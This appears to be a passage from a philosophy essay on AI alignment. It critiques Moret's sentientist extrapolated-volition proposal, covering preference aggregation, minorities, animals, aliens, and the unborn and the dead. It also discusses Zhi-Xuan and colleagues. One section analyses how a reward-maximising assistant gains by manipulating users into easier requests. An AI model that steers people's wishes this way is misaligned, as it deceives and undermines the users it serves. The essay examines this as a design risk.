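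Moret thinks the position of sentient non-humans is worse than that of women under the men's version, because people generally care less about beings who are unlike them. If men had spent decades confining women from birth, in constant pain, and killing most of them before adulthood, he argues, we would be even less willing to trust what men would want on reflection. He thinks factory farming is comparable evidence about humans. There may be a problem even if everyone comes to oppose cruelty. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* questions whether we can be confident that no human would still want some wild nature left as it is, or a rural life among unmodified animals for as long as the universe lasts.

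If a superintelligence spread wild animals to other planets, or ran huge numbers of simulated minds for research, the suffering could far exceed all the suffering in history. Moret therefore thinks even a small chance of this is a strong reason to prefer SCEV.

This is a good argument that leaving animals out is risky, but it doesn't show that we would know how to include them. Women can tell us what they want, and their considered wishes would presumably be much like men's. But Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel would want after reflection. The AI would build a detailed model of the squirrel's mind, give the model more knowledge and better reasoning, and see what it then preferred. The model might want things that no squirrel has ever wanted. Its preferences about pain and hunger might reasonably count as the squirrel's, but on anything more complicated, it seems closer to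 a new being whose preferences we have created.

### Predators, aliens and the missing rule

Moret quotes Baum's three questions and agrees that designers can't leave them to the AI. He discusses at length whose views count and sketches how to measure those views using detailed models of minds. But he gives no rule for combining the views of beings that disagree, so we can't say what SCEV would do about the 510 people who wish to harm a minority of 49, or whether 20 quadrillion ants would outvote us.

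Moret's definition refers to what all sentient beings would agree they want. If that means unanimous agreement, everyone has a veto, and no majority could have the AI harm a minority. But the AI also couldn't close a factory farm if even one farmer still wanted it open after reflection. Moret says the AI would almost certainly prevent immense suffering because the victims would oppose it so strongly. For that to be true, the AI has to weigh the victims' wishes against everyone else's rather than require unanimity.

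His reply about predators also depends on weighing. Extrapolated lions might still want to hunt, and a superintelligence might help them. Moret answers that the wishes of all the victims would count against this, and that the wish to be free from intense suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. The reply shows that SCEV would protect victims who are numerous, as they would be if suffering occurred on an astronomical scale. It is less reassuring about majority tyranny, where the victims are few, because the sum favoured the lions in the case of the ten lions and one buffalo.

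Critics of the proposal have asked what would happen if we discovered a vast alien civilisation whose members mildly disliked our existence. Suppose there are a trillion aliens, each of whom wants us gone with strength 1, and eight billion humans, each of whom wants to live with strength 100. The aliens' preferences add up to 1,000 billion and ours to 800 billion, so the aliens win. None of them cares enough to attack us, and they might never have organised to do so, but an AI that acted on the sum of everyone's preferences would get rid of us on their behalf.

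After reflection, the aliens might stop disliking us, or the AI might find a plan that suited both sides, such as keeping us out of their sight. Moret could hope for either, but neither is certain. An AI that followed only human wishes would not kill us to satisfy the aliens, which counts in favour of Yudkowsky's rule. But it would still have the same problem whenever enough humans mildly disliked a minority of other humans, so the problem comes mainly from adding up preferences.

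### Who counts, and when

Moret is much more definite about time. At any moment *t*, the AI should do whatever best fulfils the extrapolated preferences of the beings that exist at *t*. If its act creates new beings, it includes them from then on and decides again. If we assume that the AI adds preferences up, its score for an act is the usual weighted sum, but it uses extrapolated preferences and includes only the beings that exist at *t*.

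Moret contrasts his rule with one that counts all the beings we expect to exist after the act. Suppose the AI can either leave eight billion people in peace, satisfying a preference of strength 100 for each, or take everything those people need and use it to run ten trillion digital minds, each with a preference of strength 1 that 7 be prime. If the AI counts whoever will exist afterwards, running the digital minds scores 10,000 billion and leaving the people in peace scores 800 billion. The people who die don't count against the plan, because they don't exist afterwards. Under Moret's rule, leaving the people in peace scores 800 billion and replacing them scores nothing.

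His rule gives beings who don't yet exist no weight of their own. This prevents the AI from raising its score by creating beings who are easy to please, and from replacing someone who wants to live, as in Hart's case.

Moret's main argument can be used against his own rule. Before future beings exist, they matter to the AI only as much as present beings care about them, just as women would matter only as much as men cared about them if only men's preferences counted. Moret can answer that future beings get a say as soon as they exist, which women never would. He expects the AI to step in then and stop their suffering, which will work when it can still undo the harm. But suppose that ten billion beings alive today would each gain one unit of benefit from a factory whose waste will poison a hundred billion others in 200 years. None of the victims exists when the AI decides, and by the time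 they do, it may be too late to clean up the waste.

The rule also lets a majority enlarge itself by creating minds that agree with it. Suppose that 51 people want a monument and 49 want to keep a forest on the same site, each with strength 1. The 51 also want the AI to create a thousand new minds that share their taste for monuments, and the 49 object just as strongly. The AI creates the minds, by 51 to 49, and then counts their preferences too, so the monument wins by 1,051 to 49. To prevail, each member of the minority would now have to care more than 21 times as much as each member of the majority, up from a little more than 1.04 times before the new minds were created.

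Moret says that extrapolated beings would understand how the rule works, and so would avoid creating large numbers of easily satisfied minds that might take control of the AI. This is a good reply when nobody wants such minds. But a majority that understands the rule also knows it can entrench itself by creating allies. The minority of 49 can foresee this, but they can't prevent it unless their objections are stronger than the majority's wishes. Moret would need something more, such as a rule that new minds share the votes of whoever asked for them.

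Neither Moret nor Yudkowsky gives the dead any weight of their own. If a woman wanted the rhinoceros to survive until 2200, Moret's AI would stop counting her wish on the day she died, unless somebody still living cared about it. Moret bases his case on the capacity for good and bad experiences, which the dead no longer have. Most preference utilitarians would need a different reason for leaving the dead out.

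### An AI that changes what people want

Moret's rule prevents the AI from creating minds just to satisfy them. But an AI might also change the preferences of people who already exist, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why some designs would give it a reason to do so. Suppose an assistant earns a reward R(s, c), which depends on the state of the world *s* and the user's current instructions *c*, and tries to maximize the total over all times, Σₜ R(sₜ, cₜ). If a hard request would earn it 6 and an easy one 10, it gains 4 by persuading the user to ask for something easier. Zinke's preference adjustment machine does the same to its owner.

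They suggest an AI that compares two outcomes only when the instructions change in the same ways and at the same times in both. It would then have no preference between a future in which the user asks for the hard task and one in which he asks for the easy one, so it would have no reason to try to change his mind. If we treat the villagers' preferences like instructions, the AI wouldn't rank a future in which they are drugged against one in which they aren't, so it would have no reason to drug them or to stop somebody else from doing so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into an AI at scale.

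Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that extrapolation could solve the problem of past and future preferences. When people change their minds because they learned something, an AI can aim at what they would want with full information. But people's values also change through drift, by choice, or because they live in an oppressive or addictive environment, and the later values may be no better informed than the earlier ones. If the AI serves whatever people want now, it may manipulate them. If it combines their wishes from different times, it has to decide how much weight to give the wishes from each time, as Pettigrew does with his past and future selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful evidence of what people value but should not be the AI's goal.

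### Agreement instead of a sum

One objection to adding up different people's preferences starts with how companies already train AI systems. Developers ask many people to rate a chatbot's answers and pool the ratings. If most raters don't notice that some remarks demean a minority, the chatbot will learn to make such remarks, even though no rater wished anyone harm. Giving more weight to the people the remarks could hurt would help, and developers could even follow whoever objects most strongly.

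They think that a single AI optimising everyone's preferences would be a bad idea even if we could compare those preferences. It would have to solve the planning problems that defeated centrally planned economies, and no company or government able to build it has an incentive to make it impartial. They expect a "tyranny of creator values" instead, in which a minority tyrannises everybody else.

Moret himself has practical doubts about SCEV. An attempt to include animals might provoke a backlash that left them worse off. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. A mistake that reversed the AI's goal would be catastrophic. He claims only that there are strong reasons for SCEV, and that other reasons might outweigh them.

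Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems, each following standards that the people it affects have negotiated for its job. The standards should be ones that nobody could reasonably reject, an idea they take from Scanlon. An AI in charge of the television transmitter would then presumably free Jones, however many people were watching the football. People who can't agree could often run separate systems, provided these did little harm to anyone else.

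This protects minorities better than a sum does, but only if they are represented in the negotiations. The dead, the unborn and the hens can't negotiate, so somebody would have to speak for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow an AI to follow standards that people would agree to, even if they never meet. We could extend this to a hen by asking what someone bargaining on her behalf could reasonably reject. That person could surely reject a cage that hurts her and saves the farmer almost no money. But if better housing would put the farmer out of business, we would have to know how much her suffering matters compared with his loss, the same comparison that made the sum so hard to calculate.
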